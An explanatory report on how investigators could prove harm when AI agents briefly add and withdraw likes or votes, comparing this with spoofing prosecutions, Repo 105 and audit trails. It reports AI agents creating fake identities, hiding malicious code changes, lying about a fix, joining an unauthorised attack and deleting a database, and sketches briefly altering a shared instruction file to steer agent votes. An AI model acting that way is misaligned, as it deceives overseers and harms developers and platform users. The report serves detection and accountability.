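As far as anyone knows, people ran the campaigns on Twitter and Amazon, even where they used automated accounts. No published case has surfaced in which an AI agent changed a ranking and undid the change but left its effect in place. The closest evidence comes from incidents in which agents altered other kinds of records, from a social network where agents do the voting, and from simulations.

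### Agents that altered their own records

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven AI models on simulated hacking challenges, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also replaced the malicious code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have fixed a mistake. The maintainer refused the change.

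This involved no ranking, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the public pages no longer matched what the agent first posted, and AISI worked out the sequence of events from its own transcripts of the runs. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agent had left behind. Removing it was sensible, but anyone who studies the case now depends on the records those two organisations kept.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* classes 25 as involving both overreach and deception, and says that in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs in any of the incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the sources it lists do not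 include the AISI case, and an incident in which an agent erased its logs would be the least likely to be catalogued. METR also cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or kept private.

The most relevant reported case involving a ranking is Digg, a site where users vote on links. It reopened to the public on 14 January 2026 and shut down two months later, according to TechSpot. Digg's chief executive blamed AI agents and automated accounts for undermining its votes, and also blamed the site's failure to win users from established rivals (Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026)). Neither report mentions withdrawn votes or distinguishes AI agents from simpler bots.

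### A social network of agents

Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first weeks. They found little sign that votes sorted good material from bad. Of the comments, 97.3% had no up-votes and only 1,084 had a down-vote.

The agents' instructions explain much of this. A typical Moltbook agent fetches a file from the site every 30 minutes and carries out the steps in it. Agents ignored the site's advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the file. Limits on how often they could post changed their behaviour immediately.

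Anyone able to edit that file could therefore direct many votes. Suppose an inside agent added a step telling members to upvote a certain post, then restored the file an hour later. Most active agents would have fetched the altered version once or twice. Their votes would remain, and each would come from a separate account that had only followed its usual routine. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instructions, about one for each of the 40 days in their data, and found six changes. They could easily have missed a change that lasted an hour, as with X's published weights. Nobody has reported such an attack on Moltbook.

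The boost might also have lasted. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found posts that had stayed near the top of Moltbook's "Hot" list for over 17 days. On Reddit, new posts would have displaced them.

Even on Moltbook, it is not always clear whether an agent acted on its own or a person prompted it. Li (2026) used the 30-minute cycle to distinguish the two, since an agent left alone posts at regular intervals and prompting from a person interrupts that pattern. By this and other measures, people were behind most of the viral stories about Moltbook agents finding religion or turning against humanity.

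### Simulated campaigns

Researchers have also built small artificial networks in which they control what the agents know. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) told ten agents to promote a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 other agents playing ordinary users. They ran each of three arrangements three times.

| | Campaign agents know only the goal | They also know their teammates | They also pool strategies every five steps |
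|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per campaign post by ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The agents coordinated nearly as much when they knew who was on their team as when they planned together. If that holds outside the simulation, an investigator may find no messages between the agents. However, according to the study's main text, the agents received no coordination guidelines, while according to its appendix, the second arrangement's prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination". Knowing who was on the team may therefore not be enough to explain the change in coordination.

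The simulation also provides little evidence about rankings. Half the posts each agent saw came from accounts it followed, and the other half were a random sample. Popular posts got no better placement, so the feedback loop from the two-item example could not form. Orlando and colleagues warn that they used only one language model and that 50 agents make a small network.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports 448 trials with seven models. In each trial, 12 agents with assigned personalities wrote short posts over six rounds, updated their opinions on a question of platform policy, and voted on one another's posts. The votes decided which posts appeared in the next round.

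Usman and Williamson mainly tested whether four hostile accounts are more persuasive than one. Campaigns with more accounts usually reach more people, so they held reach constant. After the first round, every ordinary agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones, whether the hostile posts came from one account or four. On an opinion scale from −3 to +3, the four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than the single account in the four smaller models and 0.040 points less far in the three larger ones, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

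Coordinated accounts could still cause harm despite this result. The study guaranteed the hostile post a place in the feed, whereas on a real platform extra accounts can vote a post into view. The result suggests that investigators should find out how many people saw the material before drawing conclusions from the number of accounts behind it.

Ordinary agents that saw a feed ranked by likes also ended up with slightly more similar wording than agents that saw no posts. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of seeing posts at all. Neither simulation tested what happens when an agent withdraws a post or a vote, and Usman and Williamson list account deletion among their simulation's omissions.

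AI agents may favour posts that are already popular, as people do. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated 558 users of the Chinese network Weibo in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* and found that agents were much more likely to engage with posts that already had many likes and re-shares. But these counts arose during the simulation, so the agents may have been responding to more appealing posts rather than to the counts themselves. Muchnik and colleagues avoided this problem with human readers by assigning votes at random.

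The prompt also made a large difference. Likes made up 15% to 25% of the agents' actions when the prompt described liking as the usual response, and 4% to 10% when it did not. Together with the Moltbook findings, this suggests that the strength of a feedback loop among agents depends heavily on their instructions, so investigators would need to see those instructions.

None of these simulations measures what people would do. Usman and Williamson say that none of their figures is a prediction for people or any named platform. Peng and colleagues caution that human-like output does not show that agents work by human mechanisms.

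### Exposure without much effect

AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, and in a separate test they raised nearly three times as much money for charity as canvassers. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this ability has not shown up outside studies.

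A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests why. They gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot for everyday tasks and, after four weeks, changed its instructions for some participants. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued against those participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Some of the others kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

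The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert arguments had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the arguments. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third,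 but were no more persuaded. Showing that people saw manipulated material therefore doesn't prove that it changed them, and adding up exposures could badly overstate the harm.

A smaller test in the same study is closer to the problem of undone actions. In the third week, before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had told the chatbot either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101, about 60% of the original, so a short-lived instruction had a lasting effect on people. However, the participants were paid to discuss the subject, and an instruction that applied only when they raised it themselves would probably have had much less effect.

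### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender system can change people without any single suspicious act. If it learns from clicks, it can improve its results by finding what users already like, or by shifting their tastes towards things that are easier to predict or that get more clicks. Training can favour the second way because it scores well, without anyone choosing it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described this incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In a toy model of content recommendation, some learning methods raised their scores by changing the population of users they served. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting such shifts before deployment and penalising the unwanted ones. They too tested the idea on simulated users.

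The experiment on X's feed offers some evidence that a recommender can change real people, but it does not show that the algorithm had learned to do so. When a recommender does change people, an investigator has no removed like or restored setting to look for, because the cause is spread over thousands of ordinary recommendations, each of which may look reasonable.

### What would an investigator find different?

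Speed is the most obvious difference. The founder of PocketOS, a software company, said an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds (Williams, 2026, *Gone in 9 seconds*). An agent could add and remove a like just as quickly. But speed does not help much when the audience is human. In the two-item example, the likes had to stay up for 15 minutes to give visitors time to click. When the audience also consists of agents, the whole sequence can be shorter. On Moltbook, half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds.

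An agent can also run as many copies, which makes it harder to tell who acted. When the AI company Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an agent had broken into its systems, it did not know which model was involved or who was running it. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own, according to the forensic software company ElcomSoft. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had set up a shared message board, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Outside a company's own tests, an operator may never come forward. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that one person can run a fleet of agents and deny owning them.

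Copies can also look coordinated when they are not. Moltbook agents that have never interacted may act at similar times because they follow the same file. The clustering method that exposed the like-and-unlike groups on Twitter could wrongly flag these agents as coordinated.

An investigator can question a person weeks later, but an agent's working context may disappear when its session ends. A new session of the same model has no memory of the action and can only reconstruct it from surviving records. The action's consequences can still outlast the session. In the AISI tests, one agent left messages and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found them and reused its accounts and files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that Moltbook's rankings help determine which instructions agents encounter, and that some agents can install new skills from outside sources. A post that ranked highly for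 an hour could therefore lead agents to install software that stays on their machines after the post has dropped in the rankings.

Intent is harder to establish for an AI agent than for a person. AISI still could not say when its agent understood that it was acting on the real internet. According to iTnews, the agent judged in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Investigators may also have human decisions to examine. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the choices of the people who set it up.

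An agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence. In the GitHub case, the agent's public explanation was false. PocketOS's agent wrote what looked like a confession, saying it had "violated every principle" it was given, but a model can write a plausible confession without access to what caused the action. Even reasoning written before an action may not reflect its real cause, so Anthropic treats such reasoning cautiously when it investigates misbehaviour. It also considers what other options the agent had, and whether the behaviour changes in similar runs or when researchers alter the conditions.

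## How do fraud investigators prove harm from withdrawn actions?

Financial investigators have long dealt with people who withdraw an action once it has worked. The nearest match to a briefly added like is *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. The spoofer's victims see no sign of a cancelled order, but the exchange still has a record of it, and the spoofer has usually also made a genuine trade that nobody can withdraw. Investigators of rankings often have neither a record of the withdrawn action nor a permanent action like that trade.

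### A large order appears and vanishes

An exchange lists traders' offers to buy and sell in an *order book*. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares of a company at $10.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $10.02. A trader who wants 100 shares could pay $10.02 each. Instead, the trader adds a sell order for 8,000 shares at $10.05, a price nobody is likely to accept.

| | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Buyers' share of the total | Cheapest offer |
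|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | $10.02 |
| The large sell order appears | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | $10.02 |
| Other sellers expect a fall and cut their prices | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | $10.00 |
| The trader buys 100 shares | 1,000 | 8,900 | 10% | $10.00 |
| The trader cancels the large order | 1,000 | 900 | 53% | soon back to $10.02 |

The trader has saved 2 cents a share, or $2 in all, at the expense of whoever sold. The trader can then do the opposite, using a large buy order to push the price up before selling the shares.

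The trick carries a risk, because someone might accept the large order. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, work out when it is worth taking. In their simplest case, a trader wants two shares, and the cheapest two on offer cost 10 and 11, so buying now costs 21. A moment later, all prices will have risen by one with probability $\bar{p}$ or fallen by one otherwise. Waiting therefore costs $19 + 4\bar{p}$ on average. A fake sell order lowers the probability of a rise to $p$, but with probability $q$ somebody accepts it, and the trader loses 1 by buying that share back. The average cost becomes

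$$C = 19 + 4p + q.$$

If rises and falls are equally likely, waiting costs 21, the same as buying now. If the fake order cuts the chance of a rise to 0.3 and has a 0.1 chance of being accepted, the cost falls to 20.3. Spoofing costs less than waiting whenever $q$, the chance that the fake order is accepted, is less than $4(\bar{p} - p)$, where $\bar{p}$ and $p$ are the chances of a rise without and with the fake order. A spoofer therefore wants an order that others will notice but probably won't accept, which usually means placing it a little away from the best price.

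### How prosecutors showed intent

Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, because prices move and an offer can stop making sense within a second. Li, Polukarov and Ventre (2023), in *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools*, found that traders eventually cancelled about 98.6% of the open orders in their data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A cancelled order, like a removed "like" on a post, is therefore little proof of wrongdoing by itself.

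US law deals with this by focusing on the trader's intent. Congress banned spoofing on futures markets in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors must prove that the trader had this intent when placing the order, but not that the order moved the price.

Michael Coscia was the first person a US jury convicted under this provision. He traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The appeals court upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), an opinion that sets out the evidence in detail.

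In one round of copper trading, Coscia offered to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. He then placed large buy orders at rising prices until someone took his offer. Next, he bid $3.2750 for five contracts and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at falling prices until someone sold to him. He cancelled the large orders immediately. The round took about two-thirds of a second.

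A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the difference of $0.0005 a pound earned him $12.50 per contract, or $62.50 for the round. He did this tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks, in copper and other markets, and made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could have accepted them. The prosecution answered with evidence about how his software worked and what it did:

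- Its designer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". The software cancelled them after a set time, often milliseconds, or as soon as someone accepted part of one or all of a small order.
- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders accepted 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. A compliance director at another exchange testified that most traders use one order size and have one cancellation rate.
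- Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of the large orders from other high-speed traders.
- His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

Judge Ripple wrote that no single item necessarily establishes spoofing, but that a jury could infer intent from all of them together. The opinion also distinguishes spoofing from lawful orders that come with cancellation instructions. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is canceled unless all of it is filled immediately, but the trader who places it hopes it will be filled.

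This kind of proof needs many repetitions. A rate of 0.08% is informative when measured across thousands of orders, but an agent that adds and removes one like leaves no pattern to compare. The best evidence then would be the agent's instructions and its record of its steps, which are the counterpart of the designer's testimony.

### Who gained, and how much did others lose?

Because the profitable trade survives, investigators can work backwards from it. They look for accounts that traded at a good price while a large order stood on the other side of the book, then check who placed that order. In Coscia's case, both orders were his. If two apparently unrelated accounts had placed them, investigators would also have had to connect the accounts.

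The price changes are usually tiny. Coscia's copper trades exploited the smallest change the exchange allows. *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (Tuccella, Nadler and Şerban, 2021) describes a suspected case on the Kraken exchange in March 2020, in which someone repeatedly placed and cancelled buy orders for 1,500 units of the cryptocurrency ether. The price rose by 20 cents, well under 1%, in about 30 seconds. Part of that rise might have happened without the orders.

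In principle, a victim's loss is the number of units traded multiplied by the difference between the actual price and the price without the fake order. In the share example, that is 100 × $0.02 = $2. The price without the fake order never existed, so someone has to estimate it, for example from the price just before the fake order appeared.

Traders at Coscia's trial gave vaguer loss figures for longer periods. A witness from the trading firm Citadel said the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. Another firm's witness said it lost $10,000 over an hour, and a third said his firm "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars" overall. The trial judge increased Coscia's sentence based on an estimated loss, and the appeals court upheld the increase. Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Michael Coscia*, lists a precedent on when a defendant's gain can be used in place of the victims'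 loss.

Gains are easier to calculate than victims' losses, but they can be a poor substitute. JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay about $920 million over spoofing by its traders in metals and US government bond markets. In its order, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) divided this into about $312 million for victims' losses, $172 million in surrendered gains and a $436 million penalty. The victims' losses were almost twice the bank's gains, although settlement figures are partly negotiated.

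Putting a figure on the harm from a larger market disturbance is harder still. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. US authorities said that his orders had contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official report on the crash, published by regulators' staff in September 2010, had emphasised a fund's automated sale of $4.1 billion of futures and did not mention Sarao. He gave up about $12.9 million, the profit that authorities attributed to his scheme, so nobody had to calculate his share of the crash.

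A manipulated ranking poses the same difficulty. An investigator may be able to show much more convincingly what a seller gained from a higher position than how much it harmed everyone else.

### Why the cancelled order is still on record

An exchange must track every order to match buyers with sellers. In the Coinbase data, an order that joins the book leaves an "open" record, and a later "match" or "cancelled" record shows what happened to it. Each record has a timestamp precise to a microsecond. Cancelling an order adds an entry without removing the earlier one, so an investigator can still see the order's price and size. Twitter's deletion notices, by contrast, did not include the deleted content.

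One exchange's records may not be enough, because US shares trade in many places and a spoofer can place the fake order in one and the real order in another. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), long had to piece together data from several sources. Its main system for requesting data from brokers covers only completed trades, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In the share example, that system would show the purchase of 100 shares but not the 8,000-share order that lowered the price.

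In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a Consolidated Audit Trail for US shares and options. It records when a broker receives an order and every later transfer, change, cancellation and trade. It links these events under one identifier, so investigators can follow an order from firm to firm. Another identifier links a customer's orders across brokers without revealing the customer's name. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024. The audit trail does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded the trades of Coscia or Sarao, which investigators reconstructed from other records.

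In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $56 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was over $248 million. Trading had grown far beyond expectations, and the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, partly by letting the exchanges delete data older than three years. A grand jury indicted Coscia in October 2014 for trading that began in August 2011, so under such a rule some of the records could have been deleted before the indictment.

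Its legal position is also unsettled. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for funding the CAT but left the system running, according to the law firm Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court's opinion (Eleventh Circuit, 2025) did not decide whether the CAT itself is lawful. The SEC then approved a two-year arrangement that divides the CAT's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. Opponents have challenged that arrangement too. There were also complaints about privacy, and in January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names and addresses from the CAT, so investigators must now request those details from brokers.

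On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same data. Most of their clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*), and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Two clocks that meet this standard could differ by up to 100 milliseconds, about a seventh of the length of Coscia's copper round, so even a complete record may leave doubt about which of two firms acted first.

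### Finding the fake order among honest ones

With billions of orders to search, investigators need a way to narrow them down. Tao and colleagues use the fact that a successful spoofer must make a real trade. They measure *order imbalance*, which in its simplest form is the buyers' share of all the shares in the book:

$$i = \frac{\text{shares wanted}}{\text{shares wanted} + \text{shares offered}}$$

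In the share example, an honest purchase of 100 shares would move this figure from 50% to 53%. With the fake order in place, it jumps from 10% to 53% once the trader has bought and cancelled. The full method weights each price level separately. For every trade, it tests whether the imbalance beforehand was closer to what is normal in those conditions or to what a profit-seeking spoofer would create.

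Tao and colleagues tested the approach on shares from TMX, which runs the Toronto Stock Exchange. They assume one spoofer, one exchange and a market that returns to normal as soon as the fake order disappears. Their model also cannot identify who placed the orders, and they note that in real time even a clearing house usually sees only which broker handled a trade.

Other researchers have trained models to recognise spoofing, but they have few confirmed cases to train them on. Tuccella and colleagues wrote rules that flag a cancelled order if it was large, was close to the current price and came with a jump in volatility. They then trained a model to predict, two seconds ahead, which sequences the rules would flag. The model averaged 75% accuracy across four samples, but in one it wrongly flagged 68% of normal sequences.

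Even the best result would be hard to use. In that sample, the rules flagged only about 1.1% of sequences. The model missed 10% of those and raised false alarms on 14% of the rest, so out of 1,000 sequences it would catch about 10 of the 11 flagged ones and raise nearly 140 false alarms. The accuracy figures also measure agreement with the rules, not with proven spoofing, and in the Kraken case the rules missed some of the suspicious orders.

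Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024) had a similar problem in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*. Their model was 91% accurate at telling fake buying from fake selling. When they added ordinary trading, accuracy fell only to 86%, but a stricter score that counts both misses and false alarms fell from 80 to 46. They propose that experts review the flagged cases. Cleanup is common among withdrawn likes, and confirmed cases are even scarcer than for spoofing, so an automatic flag could at most be a reason to look further.

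### Transactions that cross a reporting date

Companies publish their finances as of a single date, so a transaction in place on that date can have a lasting effect on the published figures even if the company reverses it a few days later.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, did this with transactions it called Repo 105, which the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, described in his 2010 report. A repo, or repurchase agreement, works like a short-term loan. A bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back, usually within days. The securities normally stay on the bank's balance sheet, and the promise to repay counts as debt.

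Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received, and used the larger margin to justify recording a sale. Just before the end of a quarter, it used the cash to pay off other debts, which made both its assets and its debts look smaller. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed money to buy the securities back.

At the end of May 2008, Repo 105 removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet. Lehman reported net leverage, a measure of its assets relative to its own capital, of 12.1. Valukas calculated that it would have been 13.9 without Repo 105. Buying the securities back restored the balance sheet but did not correct the published ratio, just as reverting vandalism on Wikipedia does not correct a snapshot that already contains it.

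Valukas could show this because Lehman's records contained both halves of each transaction, and its use of these transactions rose sharply at the end of each quarter. He only had to recalculate the ratio with the securities included to see the effect. Investors' losses are harder to establish because they depend on what people would have done if they had seen a ratio of 13.9 instead of 12.1.

Even with these records, US authorities brought no criminal charges over Repo 105. Valukas did find grounds for claims against several executives and Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, which paid $10 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by New York State. Much of the dispute was about whether accounting rules allowed the treatment and what Lehman should have disclosed. A platform with perfect logs could face a similar dispute if its rules don't clearly forbid a brief change.

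Auditors also look for such manipulation while a company is still operating. A company's books consist of *journal entries*, each recording one change to its accounts. Accountants normally correct an entry by adding a second one that reverses it, so both remain visible. US auditing standards require auditors to test journal entries for signs of fraud, especially those made at the end of a reporting period. Other warning signs are entries with little explanation, in rarely used accounts, or by people who don't usually make them.

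A reversal soon after the reporting date can be another sign, but many such reversals are routine. For instance, accountants may estimate an unpaid bill in December and reverse the estimate when the invoice arrives in January. Auditors therefore ask for the invoice or other evidence that would explain the original entry and its reversal.

Before testing the entries, auditors check that they have all of them, often by adding the entries to the opening balance and comparing the result with the closing balance. This check doesn't detect a missing entry if the entry that reversed it is also missing. Suppose an account starts at 100 and has entries of +20, +50 and −50, so it ends at 120. If someone removes the last two entries, the remaining one still gives 120. For the same reason, adding up likes would miss a like that was later removed. If the entries are numbered, a gap in the numbers would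 reveal that something was missing.

### What may a court infer from missing records?

When a person or company destroys records, courts can assume that the missing evidence would have hurt whoever destroyed it, but US federal courts do so only under strict conditions. For electronic records in civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when information that should have been kept for a lawsuit is lost because a party didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and it can't be restored or replaced. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the information was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. If the party was merely careless, the judge can still order milder remedies if the loss harmed the other side.

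A court can let a jury draw conclusions from deleted evidence, as it did in Google's dispute with the games company Epic over Google's app store. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting, and Google left that choice to them even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. In 2023 the judge found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the case. He told the jury it could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found against the company.

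An inference drawn from missing records is of limited help with undone actions on platforms. A platform that routinely deletes its records of withdrawn likes after a week, before anyone expects a lawsuit, has usually broken no duty to preserve them. The inference would also do little to show the size of the effect. A jury might accept that the missing logs showed manipulation and still have no basis for deciding how many sales a competitor lost.

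The rule depends on what a party to the lawsuit intended, and an AI agent that deletes its own logs is not a party. If its operator neither ordered nor wanted the deletion, a court might treat the deletion as the operator's carelessness, which would not justify the strongest inference.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Every trader in a given share on a given exchange faces the same order book, which an investigator can reconstruct for any moment. A personalised feed has no single ranking to reconstruct, because the same post may have been third for one user, fortieth for another and absent for everyone else. Combining the records of even a few dozen stock exchanges took a new system and over a decade of work.

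Traders are also easier to identify than users of most online platforms. Brokers must verify their customers' identities, so investigators can trace a suspicious account to a person or company even if the CAT no longer contains the name. On most platforms, anyone can open an account with an email address and open another if the first is purged, as the sellers of fake trends on Twitter did.

An investigator can put a definite sum on the loss from a bad trade after estimating what the price would have been without the fake order. Some harm from manipulated rankings can also be measured in money. The Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews gained measurable sales, and competitors presumably lost some. But the harm done by the "Syrians get out" hashtag has no obvious monetary value, and a hashtag's place on a trending list doesn't show how many opinions it changed.

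Spoofing is also riskier than adding a like. The spoofer may have to honour the fake order, and Coscia's large orders at times put up to $50 million at risk. He cancelled quickly because of that risk, and his speed became evidence against him. An account that adds a like risks no money, so it can leave the like up for a day before removing it, as an honest user might. No one "accepts" a like either, so likes have no direct equivalent to the contrast between 35.61% and 0.08%. The closest might be an account that withdraws nearly all its likes for one seller's products but hardly any of its other likes.

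The effects of the two kinds of manipulation also differ in how long they last. The detection method above relies on the market returning to normal once the fake order is gone, but in the two-item example, the order of the items never returns to normal by itself. An investigator who looks for a jump and a quick recovery could miss the cases that do lasting damage. Those cases also have no natural date at which to stop counting the harm.

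The financial approach works best on AI agents when someone is selling a product, because an investigator can ask which product gained, who owns it and whether the owner had any connection to the agent. It is least useful when the agent has no stake in the result, such as when it changes a platform's settings by mistake.

### Can an AI agent intend to cancel?

The court could consider Coscia's own intent, rather than his software's, because he had commissioned the software, its designer explained what he had asked for, and its cancellation rules showed its purpose. If a person tells an AI agent to like a product for an hour so that it rises in the rankings, the prompt can likewise be evidence of that person's intent.

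An agent is harder to judge if it was told only to increase sales and discovered for itself that brief likes work. A trading agent can also discover such a tactic without anyone suggesting it, if the rewards favour it. Tao and colleagues cite research by Miranda and colleagues, who modelled a trader that learns by trial and error to make its investments grow as fast as possible. It always ended up using spoofing or *pinging*, a related tactic, unless the market added extra costs or fines.

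The US spoofing provision may not cover the person behind such an agent. In 2013 guidance, the CFTC interpreted it as requiring a degree of intent beyond recklessness. Someone who carelessly let an agent trade without expecting it to spoof might therefore not have violated the provision. Other duties, such as a firm's duty to supervise its trading, could still apply.

Investigators could judge the agent by how it decides. Ripple distinguished orders that a trader cancels because of a later event from orders that the trader never meant to complete. To test for this difference, investigators could run the same agent many times and vary what happens after it adds the like. If it removes the like only when it learns that the product is faulty, the removal looks like a change of mind. If it removes the like whenever the product has risen, whatever else it learns, the removal was probably part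 of the plan. This test, which can't be done on a human trader, requires the same model, instructions and tools. It also shows only a tendency, which is weaker than proof of what the agent did on one occasion.

Another solution is to remove the need to prove intent. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, a regulator can act on orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, without proving that the trader meant to deceive. A similar rule for rankings would avoid arguments about what an agent intended. It would be too harsh as a basis for punishment, because it would also catch people who like something by accident. It is better suited to deciding whether to correct the ranking, since a competitor who lost a place is equally worse off whether or not the agent planned to remove its like.

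## Which traces does an investigator need?

Unlike an exchange, a platform may keep no record of an action that someone has withdrawn. Investigators depend on *traces*, which are any records that let them reconstruct an action or its effect. A platform has to start collecting most of these before anything goes wrong.

An investigator must be able to tell from the traces who the agent was acting for, what it did and undid, what the ranking system read in the meantime, what that system then showed people, and how they responded.

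### The records and their fields

| Record | Fields to keep |
|---|---|
| Original action | Event number and time; account, agent, model version and session; the person or company behind the agent, and their instruction or approval; the item or setting; its value before and after |
| Reversal | The same fields, plus the event number of the action it withdraws and whether the agent, another user or the platform withdrew it |
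| Ranking computation | Time; versions of the code, settings and model; last event number included; candidate items with their inputs and scores; random seed; selection probabilities |
| Exposure log | Who saw the page and when; which items it contained and in which positions; which ranking computation produced it |
| Response | The click, follow or purchase; its time; the page view it came from |

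The *exposure log* records which items the platform showed to whom, in which position, and which version of the ranking system chose them. Without it, an investigator can establish that a like existed but not that it changed what anyone saw.

The last event number shows whether a ranking included a particular event, such as a like added at 10:00. The ranking's time alone doesn't show this, because a ranking computed at 10:05 may rely on counts stored at 9:55. Some ranking systems also leave part of the order to chance, for example to try out new items. A random seed is the number from which software generates these choices, and the same seed with the same code and inputs reproduces them. A selection probability is the chance an item had of getting its position. If item A got the top slot with a 10% chance, an investigator can see that luck was involved.

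To find out who an agent acted for, investigators may need records from several organisations. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's agent, and any of the three could be at fault. The paper proposes that the user's software, each agent and each outside service keep separate records with a shared identifier.

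### One like, added and removed

Suppose items A and B have 100 points each, and B is on top because it is newer. As in the earlier example, the top slot gets 60 clicks an hour, the second gets 40, and every click adds a point. An agent adds one like to A and removes it an hour later.

An *append-only* list is one that software can add to but not change. For this hour it might contain:

| Event | Time | What happened | Details |
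|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 9:59:50 | Ranking computed | Includes events up to 40; A 100, B 100; B first |
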